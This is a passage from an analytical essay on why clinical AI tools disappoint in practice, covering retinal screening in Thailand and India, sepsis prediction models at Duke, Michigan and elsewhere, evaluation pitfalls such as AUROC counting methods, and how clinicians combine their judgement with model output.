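The fieldwork took place alongside a larger study of the system's accuracy on new patients. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected sight-threatening retinopathy with an accuracy of 94.7%, a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists who read the same photographs had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 95.5%, so the system found more of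 the dangerous cases with about the same rate of false alarms.

This does not conflict with what the nurses said, because the accuracy figures don't measure whether each answer took two minutes or an hour, or whether the nurse photographed each eye once or four times. They also leave out the wages lost by a patient who spends a day travelling to a specialist and turns out to be healthy.

The number of referrals is closer to what the nurses were complaining about. In the study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred. But this total includes people with signs of disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight, so we can't tell from it how many referrals were unnecessary. Whatever the reasons, referring nearly a third of patients requires many specialist appointments.

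The study also provided labour that an ordinary clinic would not have. A regional retina specialist read every image as a safety measure. This is a reasonable precaution in a trial, but Thailand's 200 specialists could not do it for millions of people, and that shortage is a large part of why the country needs the system.

*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on the study, points out that the national programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so results might be worse if they did the checking. It describes several expected benefits, including less work for graders and better attendance at follow-up appointments, as "implied but unproven". It also warns that a patient who is referred promptly may still find that no specialist is available. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*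 (2026) has since reported that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up. This helps patients who need treatment, but it also means that more people will attend appointments they did not need.

### Nurses on the telephone at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina planned much of the work that came with Sepsis Watch, a system that forecasts sepsis in its emergency department, which has about 80,000 visits a year. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020) describes a model developed from 42,000 hospital stays. The model estimates the chance that a patient will meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within four hours, and it updates the estimate every hour from the health record, so nobody has to enter data. While the model was under development, a team of clinicians, administrators and data scientists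 worked out what staff would do with the forecasts. They built a web application that displayed the department's patients and their risks.

The designers had nurses on the hospital's rapid response team, who normally go to patients whose condition suddenly gets worse, watch the application. When it showed a patient at high risk, the nurse called the emergency doctor. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse tracked whether the patient received the recommended tests and treatment in time.

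This arrangement avoided the problem that Yang and colleagues found with heart pumps, where the people at the computer could not reach the people making the decision. But it was far from unremarkable, because it interrupted a busy doctor with a phone call. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the installation. The calls could be frequent. During the six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk, according to the summary in *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

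Madeleine Clare Elish, one of Sendak's co-authors, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the nurses' side of this in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a report for the research institute Data & Society. They found that the calls took more skill than the plan had allowed for. A nurse from another team would call a doctor to suggest that a patient might have sepsis, though usually only the doctor had seen the patient. Doctors in most hospitals do not expect to get diagnostic suggestions this way, and some found the calls irritating. The nurse also could not explain the score, because the model gave no reasons for it.

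The nurses found ways to handle this. They read the patient's chart before calling so that they could discuss symptoms and test results as well as a number. They also thought about when to call and how to put things to a particular doctor. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", meaning the work of mending the disruption that a new technology causes so that people can use it. The hospital had assigned the nurses to watch the screen and make the calls, but the tact and preparation were mostly their own idea, and a measure of the model's accuracy would not capture that extra effort.

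Other hospitals could therefore buy the same model and get much worse results. Researchers have since tested it on 205,005 patient visits at the four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. A test like that can't show whether Summa has nurses with time to watch a screen all day or whether its emergency doctors would listen to them.

Nurses have also had this role outside Duke. In an emergency department that used another sepsis system, later linked with fewer deaths, nurses received the alerts and passed about 55% of them on to doctors, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. The designers chose nurses because they opened patients' charts more often, whereas a doctor with 15 or 20 patients might never see the alert. This spared doctors almost half the interruptions, but nurses had to assess every alert first, including the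 false ones.

Sepsis Watch may still have been a good use of the nurses' time. Elish and Watkins described the work but did not measure how many hours it took or what the nurses would otherwise have been doing. If the calls led to earlier treatment for even a few patients with sepsis, most hospitals would probably consider them worthwhile. The complaint is that a hospital cannot weigh this work against the tool's benefits if it does not know that the work exists.

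### Longer queues and more forms

Small clinics can take on less extra work than a large American hospital. Dakuo Wang and colleagues (2021), in *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural Clinics*, observed and interviewed 22 clinicians at six rural clinics in China that had a decision tool called Brilliant Doctor. They found that the tool did not fit the way these clinics worked, because the clinicians saw many patients and often did not have time to enter everything the tool needed to suggest a diagnosis. All of them were still positive about the future of such tools, so people can like the idea of a tool and still avoid using the one they have.

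In Kenya, a tool for predicting deaths among newborn babies created paperwork for staff. Researchers had already built the model behind it, which had an AUROC above 0.80. In *Usability and Workflow Integration of a Machine Learning–Derived Neonatal Risk Predictor*, Nyatuka, Macharia and colleagues (2026) describe turning the model's inputs into a paper form and introducing it at three health facilities from August to November 2025. Staff completed the form for 400 babies, recording 21 items about the mother, the pregnancy, the birth and the baby on the day of birth and the day after.

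Afterwards, eight of the ten nurses and midwives who answered a survey agreed that the form helped to identify high-risk babies early. But four of the ten said that it added to their paperwork burden when there were many patients, and three worried that it repeated existing forms. The heads of all three units mentioned staff shortages, and two mentioned having to keep parallel records. Staff most need help picking out the babies in most danger when the ward is crowded, which is also when they have the least time to fill in a form.

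The survey may well understate the problem. Only ten of the 43 neonatal staff at the three facilities took part, which Nyatuka and colleagues attribute to staff availability. Those with the heaviest workloads were probably less likely to be free for a 20-to-30-minute questionnaire. The researchers suggest that even 30 extra seconds per baby could be too much on a busy shift, but they did not time anyone. They also did not test whether the form improved care, so we can't say whether any benefit justified the time.

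Duke avoided this kind of burden by taking data directly from the health record, which only works where the information is already in a computer. At a clinic with paper records, someone has to write down or type in every item, so a more accurate model that needs more items will add to that work.

### Do later versions fix it?

One could object that new technology usually causes trouble when people first install it, and that these problems are temporary. Clinics can improve their lighting and internet connection, nurses get faster with practice, and developers change the product in response to early complaints. If so, studies of a tool's first months mostly capture temporary problems and provide little evidence of how the tool will perform in the long run.

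The Thai record gives this reply some support. Google's researchers stopped the automatic referrals during the study, and the system has since spread well beyond those clinics. Jackie Wang (2025), Google's country director in Thailand, announced in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* that Perceptra would license the system and support about a million free screenings in the country over ten years. Hassidim and Chou (2026) reported in *Google Research at The Check Up* that by March 2026 the system had provided over a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia, and that patients could get a result in as little as two minutes. Hospitals would be unlikely to keep using it at this scale if it regularly halted work in their clinics.

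These are Google's own figures, though, and Hassidim and Chou don't break them down by country, so they are of little use for judging Thailand. The Thai plan works out at 100,000 screenings a year. Wang puts the number of people with diabetes in Thailand at 6 million, so the plan would reach fewer than one in 50 of them annually. When Google announced its licences for India and Thailand, the companies involved still needed local regulatory approval, and use of the system in Thai public hospitals was still only planned. More importantly, a count of screenings doesn't measure retakes, queues or wasted journeys. A registered Thai study listed in Veeva's *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand* has a more useful design, comparing AI screening with staff screening among 34,500 participants.

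The best evidence on whether the same Google system kept rejecting photographs comes from India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 photographs taken with the system at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. The system detected disease very well, and all the patients in the sample with severe retinopathy got a referral. But it classified 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, close to the rate that had caused trouble in Thailand.

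Three ophthalmologists also graded each of these photographs and found only 13.1% ungradable. The system had rejected 947 pictures and the ophthalmologists 596, so at least 351 of the system's rejections, more than a third, were pictures that specialists could read. Many of the others were probably unreadable to anyone. The share of ungradable pictures was 32.5% among patients over 60 and 14.9% among younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that this may be because older people more often have cloudy eyes or pupils that do not widen fully. A software update cannot do much to make photographs of eyes with cataracts readable.

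The Indian clinics were better prepared for poor photographs. Staff could take up to three of each eye, and if none was good enough, they used drops to widen the pupil and tried again. Some of the rejections in the sample may have been first attempts that were followed by a usable photograph, in which case fewer than a fifth of patients would have needed a referral for this reason. But the clinics referred anyone with an ungradable picture of either eye, which could push the share of patients referred back up. The sample also combines four and a half years of photographs, so the rate may have fallen over that time. Still, Brant and colleagues write that ungradable photographs impose "significant costs on both patients and health care systems", which suggests that the problem has not been solved.

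Google could reduce rejections by lowering the quality threshold, and Brant and colleagues say that each institution could in principle choose its own. The system would then have to diagnose more people from dark or blurred pictures, and would presumably make more mistakes. A different system tested at an Indian health centre, described in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, accepted all but four of 686 eyes, although human graders considered 50 of them ungradable. Nurses using it would rarely have needed to retake a picture, but it missed most cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling in the centre of the retina that can damage sight. Its sensitivity for the condition was only 26.5%. Accepting poor pictures is not necessarily to blame, since the system may simply have been worse at finding the swelling.

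The reply is therefore right about some of the trouble in Thailand and wrong about the rest. The automatic referrals were a mistake in the rules, which the researchers had to correct only once. Unclear photographs will keep coming as long as the clinic is open, and each one needs a nurse to retake it, a specialist to read it or a patient to travel. The phone calls at Duke and the forms in Kenya also recur with each new patient. Staff may get quicker at them, but a hospital has to keep paying for the work.

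Thailand may soon have to do this on a much larger scale. In November 2026, the health ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that includes developing AI screening for retinal disease, with the aim of expanding screening from 2 million people to 4 million, according to a press release on the Thai news site Sanook (2026). The release did not name an AI system. If the chosen system rejects a fifth of its photographs, as Google's did in India, screening both eyes of 4 million people would produce about 1.6 million rejected photographs, or 8,000 for each of the 200 retinal specialists Thailand had in 2020.

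## Third view: the studies overstated the accuracy

The third view is that many tools disrupt clinical work because they were always less accurate when a nurse or doctor saw the output than their studies had reported. Phone calls and rejected photographs take up staff time even when a tool is right, but when it is often wrong, staff also have to handle false alarms. If this view is correct, clinicians are right to ignore such a tool, and moving it into the right meeting or paying someone to watch it would not help much.

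Their main example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is part of Epic Systems' electronic health record software. That software covers more than half of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic released the model's first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates the score several times an hour, and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

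### Michigan's test of the first version

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic's own documents had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

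| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, so choosing the same number of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases. Staff would have had to assess about 8 patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

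Clinicians gave 660 of those 843 patients antibiotics in good time, so an alert would have made little difference to them. It might have helped the other 183, or about one in 38 of the 6,971 patients flagged. These figures count each patient only once, however many times the score crossed the threshold.

Thirty-eight assessments for one late treatment may still be worthwhile, because sepsis kills many people. If each assessment took a nurse five minutes, the total would be a little over three hours. But the nurse may not read the thirty-eighth alert as carefully as the first, because of alert fatigue, the tendency to disregard alerts after receiving many useless ones. Epic's model had a positive predictive value of 0.12, close to the 0.11 of the heart-failure alert that doctors so often left unanswered. The Michigan study gives good reason to expect alert fatigue but doesn't demonstrate it,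 because the researchers counted alerts and did not measure how staff responded.

### Epic's reply

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes a statement from Epic calling the study's configuration "hypothetical". The company said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to "cast a wide net". It said ward doctors and nurses should have a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, and that each hospital needed to tune the model before using it. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed without the model.

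The argument about the threshold is weak. Michigan's hospital used a threshold of 6 for its own alerts, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model was already missing two-thirds of the cases and would have missed more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

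Epic made a better argument when it compared the model with what hospitals would use instead. MedCity News (2021) reports that the company cited research at University of Colorado Health, where the model was more accurate than the early warning score already in use. If both tools are mediocre, a hospital that has to choose between them may reasonably prefer the more accurate one. Epic also told TechTarget that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did.

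Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis. No single test can establish that a patient had it, so researchers decide afterwards from the records. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. His group used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

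The choice of sepsis definition can change a model's measured accuracy a lot. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.85 under a CDC definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality rules. Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's could therefore have come from definitions alone. For a nurse, though, the timing of an alert matters more than the definition, because an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is of little use even if the patient has sepsis.

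### Learning from the doctors' suspicion

Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at 2:00, suspects an infection, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Both orders go into the health record. At 2:15 the model recalculates its score, which jumps because patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis. At 2:45 the patient meets the official criteria for sepsis. A retrospective study would count this as a correct prediction made half an hour in advance, even though the doctor had suspected an infection before the score rose.

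Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the first version's accuracy came from predictions like this. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and looked for four orders that suggest a clinician already suspects sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then calculated the AUROC several times, leaving out more of the later predictions each time.

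| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before any of the four kinds of order | 0.47 |

The last figure is slightly worse than guessing. Only 5% of the patients the model flagged before any such order had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, and Jenna Wiens, who led the research, told the University of Michigan that some of the data probably encoded "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

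Another possible explanation is that early predictions are harder, because hospitals have fewer test results for a patient who has just arrived. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before any of the four kinds of order, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of Epic's drop might therefore have happened to any model, and reliance on doctors' orders explains at most the rest. Either way, Michigan's clinicians learned almost nothing from the first version that they had not already suspected.

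Even a model that doesn't use orders as input might be trained to predict the wrong moment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models are trained to predict. A forecast six hours before that moment would come an hour after these clinicians would have started treatment. But they were judging written summaries, and doctors on a busy ward would probably suspect sepsis later. Among actual patients in the Michigan study, the median order for antibiotics came only 55 minutes before the patient met that study's sepsis criteria.

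### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits to four US health systems: Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory and MetroHealth. Wong and Singh, who had found that the first version performed poorly, both took part in the study.

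The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outside researchers confirmed its figures. This accuracy did not come mainly from doctors' own decisions to test or treat. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop for Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate test.

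Hospitals that use the second version still get many false alerts. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model detected 60% of cases. The positive predictive value was then 13% at Michigan and 20% to 26% at the other three sites, roughly double the first version's. Between 74% and 87% of patients with an alert therefore did not have sepsis. For each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

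When a condition is rare, most alerts can be false even if the model scores well. The model had its best AUROC, 0.92, at MetroHealth, where it correctly left 96% of patients without sepsis unflagged. But only 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. Of 1,000 patients, the model would catch about 11 of the 18 with sepsis and raise false alerts for 39 others. Nobody overstated the AUROC, and it would mislead a hospital only if the hospital took 0.92 to mean that most alerts would be right.

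The researchers also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before the model could score them reliably. It cannot do so in a patient's first hour unless the result of a routine blood count is back. At Michigan, the excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it caught about 42% of the total. Studies of retinal screening similarly left out ungradable photographs.

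Patients who are easy to classify can also raise the AUROC. In the Massachusetts study, the patient went home from the emergency department in 68% of visits, and very few of those patients had sepsis. A model scores higher for ranking someone with sepsis above someone with a sprained ankle, though doctors don't need help telling them apart. Among patients admitted to hospital, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

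One source of error may make the model look less accurate than it is. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treats for infection can't count as a case. If the model correctly flagged a patient whom every doctor missed, the study would record a false alarm. Epic says the model is meant to find these patients. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves them out, and nobody knows how many there were.

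### Counting patients or counting predictions

The second version produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient may have hundreds of scores. Most researchers keep only each patient's highest score and check whether it is higher in patients with sepsis than in those without it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated the AUROC this way for 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston and got 0.86. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour instead, they got 0.62.

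An invented example with two patients shows how this can happen. Ann develops sepsis seven hours after she arrives, and Ben never does.

| Hours since arrival | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | 40 | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Ben | 20 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

If we use only each person's highest score, there is one comparison. Ann's 40 is higher than Ben's 30, so the AUROC is 1. If we compare each of Ann's four scores with each of Ben's, there are 16 comparisons. Ann's 12 is higher than one of Ben's scores, her 18 is higher than two, her 22 is higher than three and her 40 is higher than all four. Ann's score is therefore higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. A nurse who checked the screen at a random moment would have found the model far less helpful than the perfect score of 1 suggests.

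Tuttle and colleagues were stricter, because they compared patients at the same number of hours after arrival and averaged the results. By that method Ann outranks Ben at only two of the four times, so the AUROC is 0.5. This may be one reason their figure was so much lower than other researchers' figures. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 when they counted every prediction, and Wong and colleagues got between 0.75 and 0.85. Both studies also used versions that the hospitals had retrained on local records, whereas the Boston hospitals tested the standard version.

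Using the highest score is also a problem because patients with more scores have more chances of a high one. In the Boston study, the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19 scores. For patients with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which could contain 32. A patient with 32 scores would tend to have a higher maximum than one with 19, even if the scores were random.

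The bias can also make the model look worse. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues tried both methods on intensive care patients in Berlin. They matched patients with and without sepsis by how long the model had been scoring them, and the two AUROCs were similar. Without this matching, the AUROC based on highest scores fell, presumably because patients without sepsis then had more time to reach a high score by chance.

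The number of false alerts also depends on how they are counted. At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found 6 false alerts for each correct one when they counted patients, but 24 when they counted predictions. The first figure is useful to a doctor who wants a list of patients to watch during their stay. The second is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to every alert, although it counts an alert as false even if sepsis develops nine hours later.

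Hospitals often try to reduce the burden by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, but this can suppress a warning that is needed later. In Boston, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours after arrival reached the threshold, compared with fewer than 3% later. If a patient sets off an alert on arrival and a nurse finds nothing wrong, an eight-hour mute means that nobody is warned if sepsis develops during that time. With this kind of muting, the AUROC in the Boston study fell to 0.53. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

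### Different patients and different equipment

A model that is accurate when researchers test it can become less accurate later because the patients have changed. Statisticians call this data shift. Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses complained of too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that alerts rose at other hospitals too. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

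The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts do not show that the virus had made the model less accurate. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. They came when staff were extremely busy, and existing sepsis routines were designed for bacterial infections. The researchers point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when a hospital is short of resources. This is the second view's argument, and the nurses' complaints fit it just as well.

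Moving a model to a new hospital can have a larger effect. Do and colleagues trained a sepsis model on intensive care records from the United States, where its AUROC was 0.84. On 40,132 admissions in Berlin, it was 0.67. German doctors may treat different patients or order tests differently, and the model had learned from which tests were missing as well as from test results. Part of the drop may also come from how the researchers identified sepsis. The Berlin records had no culture results, so the researchers counted any patient who received antibiotics for at least three days as having a suspected infection.

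The accuracy of tools that read images also depends on the equipment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) discusses the retinal system that accepted nearly every photograph at an Indian health centre. The system's sensitivity was 87% in its original validation but 60 to 80% in the Indian test, and its specificity was as low as 14% for some conditions. Mirugwe attributes part of the difference to the cameras used for routine screening, which photograph the eye without drops to widen the pupil and produced poorer images than those in the validation study.

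### Predictions that change the outcome

Once clinicians act on a forecast, they may change the outcome that researchers later use to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so the hospital decides to treat only them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

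In an invented example, there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When all of them get radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones survive for six months. After the change, 60 patients with slow tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast ones do. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because it now better separates the patients who survive from those who die. Twenty more people have died, but anyone who monitored only the model's accuracy would think that it had improved.

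By contrast, a good sepsis model's AUROC may fall once doctors use it, because early treatment prevents some of the cases it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has not changed anyone's outcome and is therefore useless for that decision. For example, in a group where 40% of patients used to die, 40% would still die.

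These are proofs and simulations under simplified conditions, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a treatment that previously went to everyone or no one. They show that the problem can happen, but not how often it does in hospitals. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a plausible case involving heart-lung support machines. If a model gives stem-cell transplant patients less than a 10% chance of survival, a hospital may stop offering them the machine. More of these patients then die, as the model predicted, and doctors never find out whether newer machines would have saved some of them.

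The test of Epic's second version had a milder form of this problem, because the alerts were live at all four health systems. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which help qualify the patient as a sepsis case. This could make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions, which suggests the effect was small. But the hospitals had already been using the first version's alerts, so this doesn't rule out an effect that both versions shared. The Massachusetts and Boston studies avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff.

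### A smaller drop, and accurate tools that go unused

Sepsis may be an unusually bad case, since doctors disagree about what it is and when it starts. Bleeding inside the skull is easier to define, and a radiologist can usually confirm it on the scan. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) combined 45 studies of tools that detect such bleeding. Sensitivity fell from benchmark tests to clinical use by 0.066 for research models and 0.077 for commercial products, so the commercial products caught about 95 of every 100 bleeds in benchmark tests and 87 in the clinic.

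That loss matters, especially for a patient with one of the eight extra bleeds that the tool misses. The drop was larger, at 0.134, for bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer covering. Yet the tools still seem to have saved time, as the average time from a patient's arrival to a treatment decision fell from 92 minutes to 68. Alhasan and colleagues pooled very different studies, so their estimates of the drop and the time saved are imprecise. But if both are roughly right, a tool can lose some accuracy in the clinic and still speed up the work there. Most of these products move suspicious scans up the queue while the radiologist reads scans as usual, so a scan with a missed bleed often just waits its normal turn.

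Critics of the third view object that accurate tools also go unused. MYCIN matched Stanford's specialists but was never used on a ward. In Thailand, Google's system was about as accurate on new patients as on old photographs, but nurses still lost hours retaking photographs. People have since stopped using some accurate language-model tools too. Even if a sepsis model were much better than Epic's, someone would still have to take its alerts to the doctor, as the nurses did with Sepsis Watch.

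Inaccurate tools can also stay in use for years. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version of Epic's model to predict sepsis in real time, and more than 100 still had the first, according to Wong and colleagues. Hospital managers usually decide whether to keep such a system, so its continued presence is weak evidence that nurses and doctors pay attention to it.

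## Fourth view: clinicians and models combine badly

Even when an accurate forecast reaches the right doctor and she has time to read it, she must decide what to do if she disagrees with it. People who hold the fourth view think much of a model's value is lost at this point. Clinicians may accept a model's output when their own judgement would have been better, which researchers call automation bias. They may also give the model too little weight, which some call automation neglect. Either way, they spend extra time comparing the forecast with their own judgement.

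If this view is correct, a hospital can't work out how much a tool will help from the model's accuracy, even if it also knows how accurate its doctors are.

### Two opinions that are each right 80% of the time

Suppose a doctor and a model each assess whether the same 100 patients have pneumonia, and each gets 80 right. How well they could do together depends on which patients each gets wrong.

| Where their errors fall | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Best possible joint score |
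|---|---|---|---|---|
| On different patients | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Independently | 64 | 32 | 4 | 96 |
| On the same patients | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

If the doctor and the model are wrong about the same 20 patients, their answers never differ, so the model can't correct any of her mistakes. This could easily happen when both rely on the same blurred X-rays.

If their errors are independent, the doctor and the model are both right about 64 patients and disagree about 32. The doctor is right about 16 of those 32 and the model about the other 16. She would score 96 if she always knew which answer was right. If she can only guess, she gets 16 of the 32 right on average and scores 80, the same as without the model. She would also score 80 by always keeping her own answer or always accepting the model's. If she tends to accept the model's answer at the wrong moments and gets only 12 of the 32 right,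 her score drops to 76.

A better model is harder for a doctor to improve on. Suppose the model is right for 90 of 100 patients, the doctor is still right for 80, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26 patients, and the model is right for 18 of those. If the doctor settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, she would be right for 85 patients on average, which is better than she does alone but worse than the model. To beat the model, she would have to settle at least 19 of the 26 disagreements correctly.

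### Radiologists and a chest X-ray model

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) describes an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed X-rays of past patients from Stanford. For some patients, the radiologists also saw the clinical history, the predictions of a model called CheXpert, or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

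The model had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. But seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average and slowed them down by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history, which the model did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

When the radiologists could see the model's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18%, so they had not ignored it. The predictions helped when the model gave a condition a probability near zero and did harm when the probability was intermediate, and the two effects cancelled out. A formula that combined the radiologists' estimates with the model's reached an AUROC of 0.88, so coinciding errors were not the whole problem either.

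Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lost benefit to two mistakes. One was automation neglect, in which the radiologists gave the model's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition, and the model's output is ten times as common in patients without it. By Bayes's theorem, her estimate should fall to about 9%. If she gave the evidence a quarter of its proper weight, her estimate would fall only to 35%.

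The radiologists also counted the same evidence twice. For example, a faint shadow on the X-ray may already have led a radiologist to put the risk at 30%. The model then predicts 40%, largely because of the same shadow. Since 40% is well above the usual rate of the condition, she treats the prediction as new evidence of disease and raises her estimate. When the model's predictions were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

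Some of this might improve with practice. The radiologists had seen only 50 examples of the model's output before they started, and nobody told them afterwards which answers were right. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so they were probably not just being careless. Results also varied a lot around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the model.

### When the advice is wrong

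Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how a systematically wrong model affects clinicians' diagnoses. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

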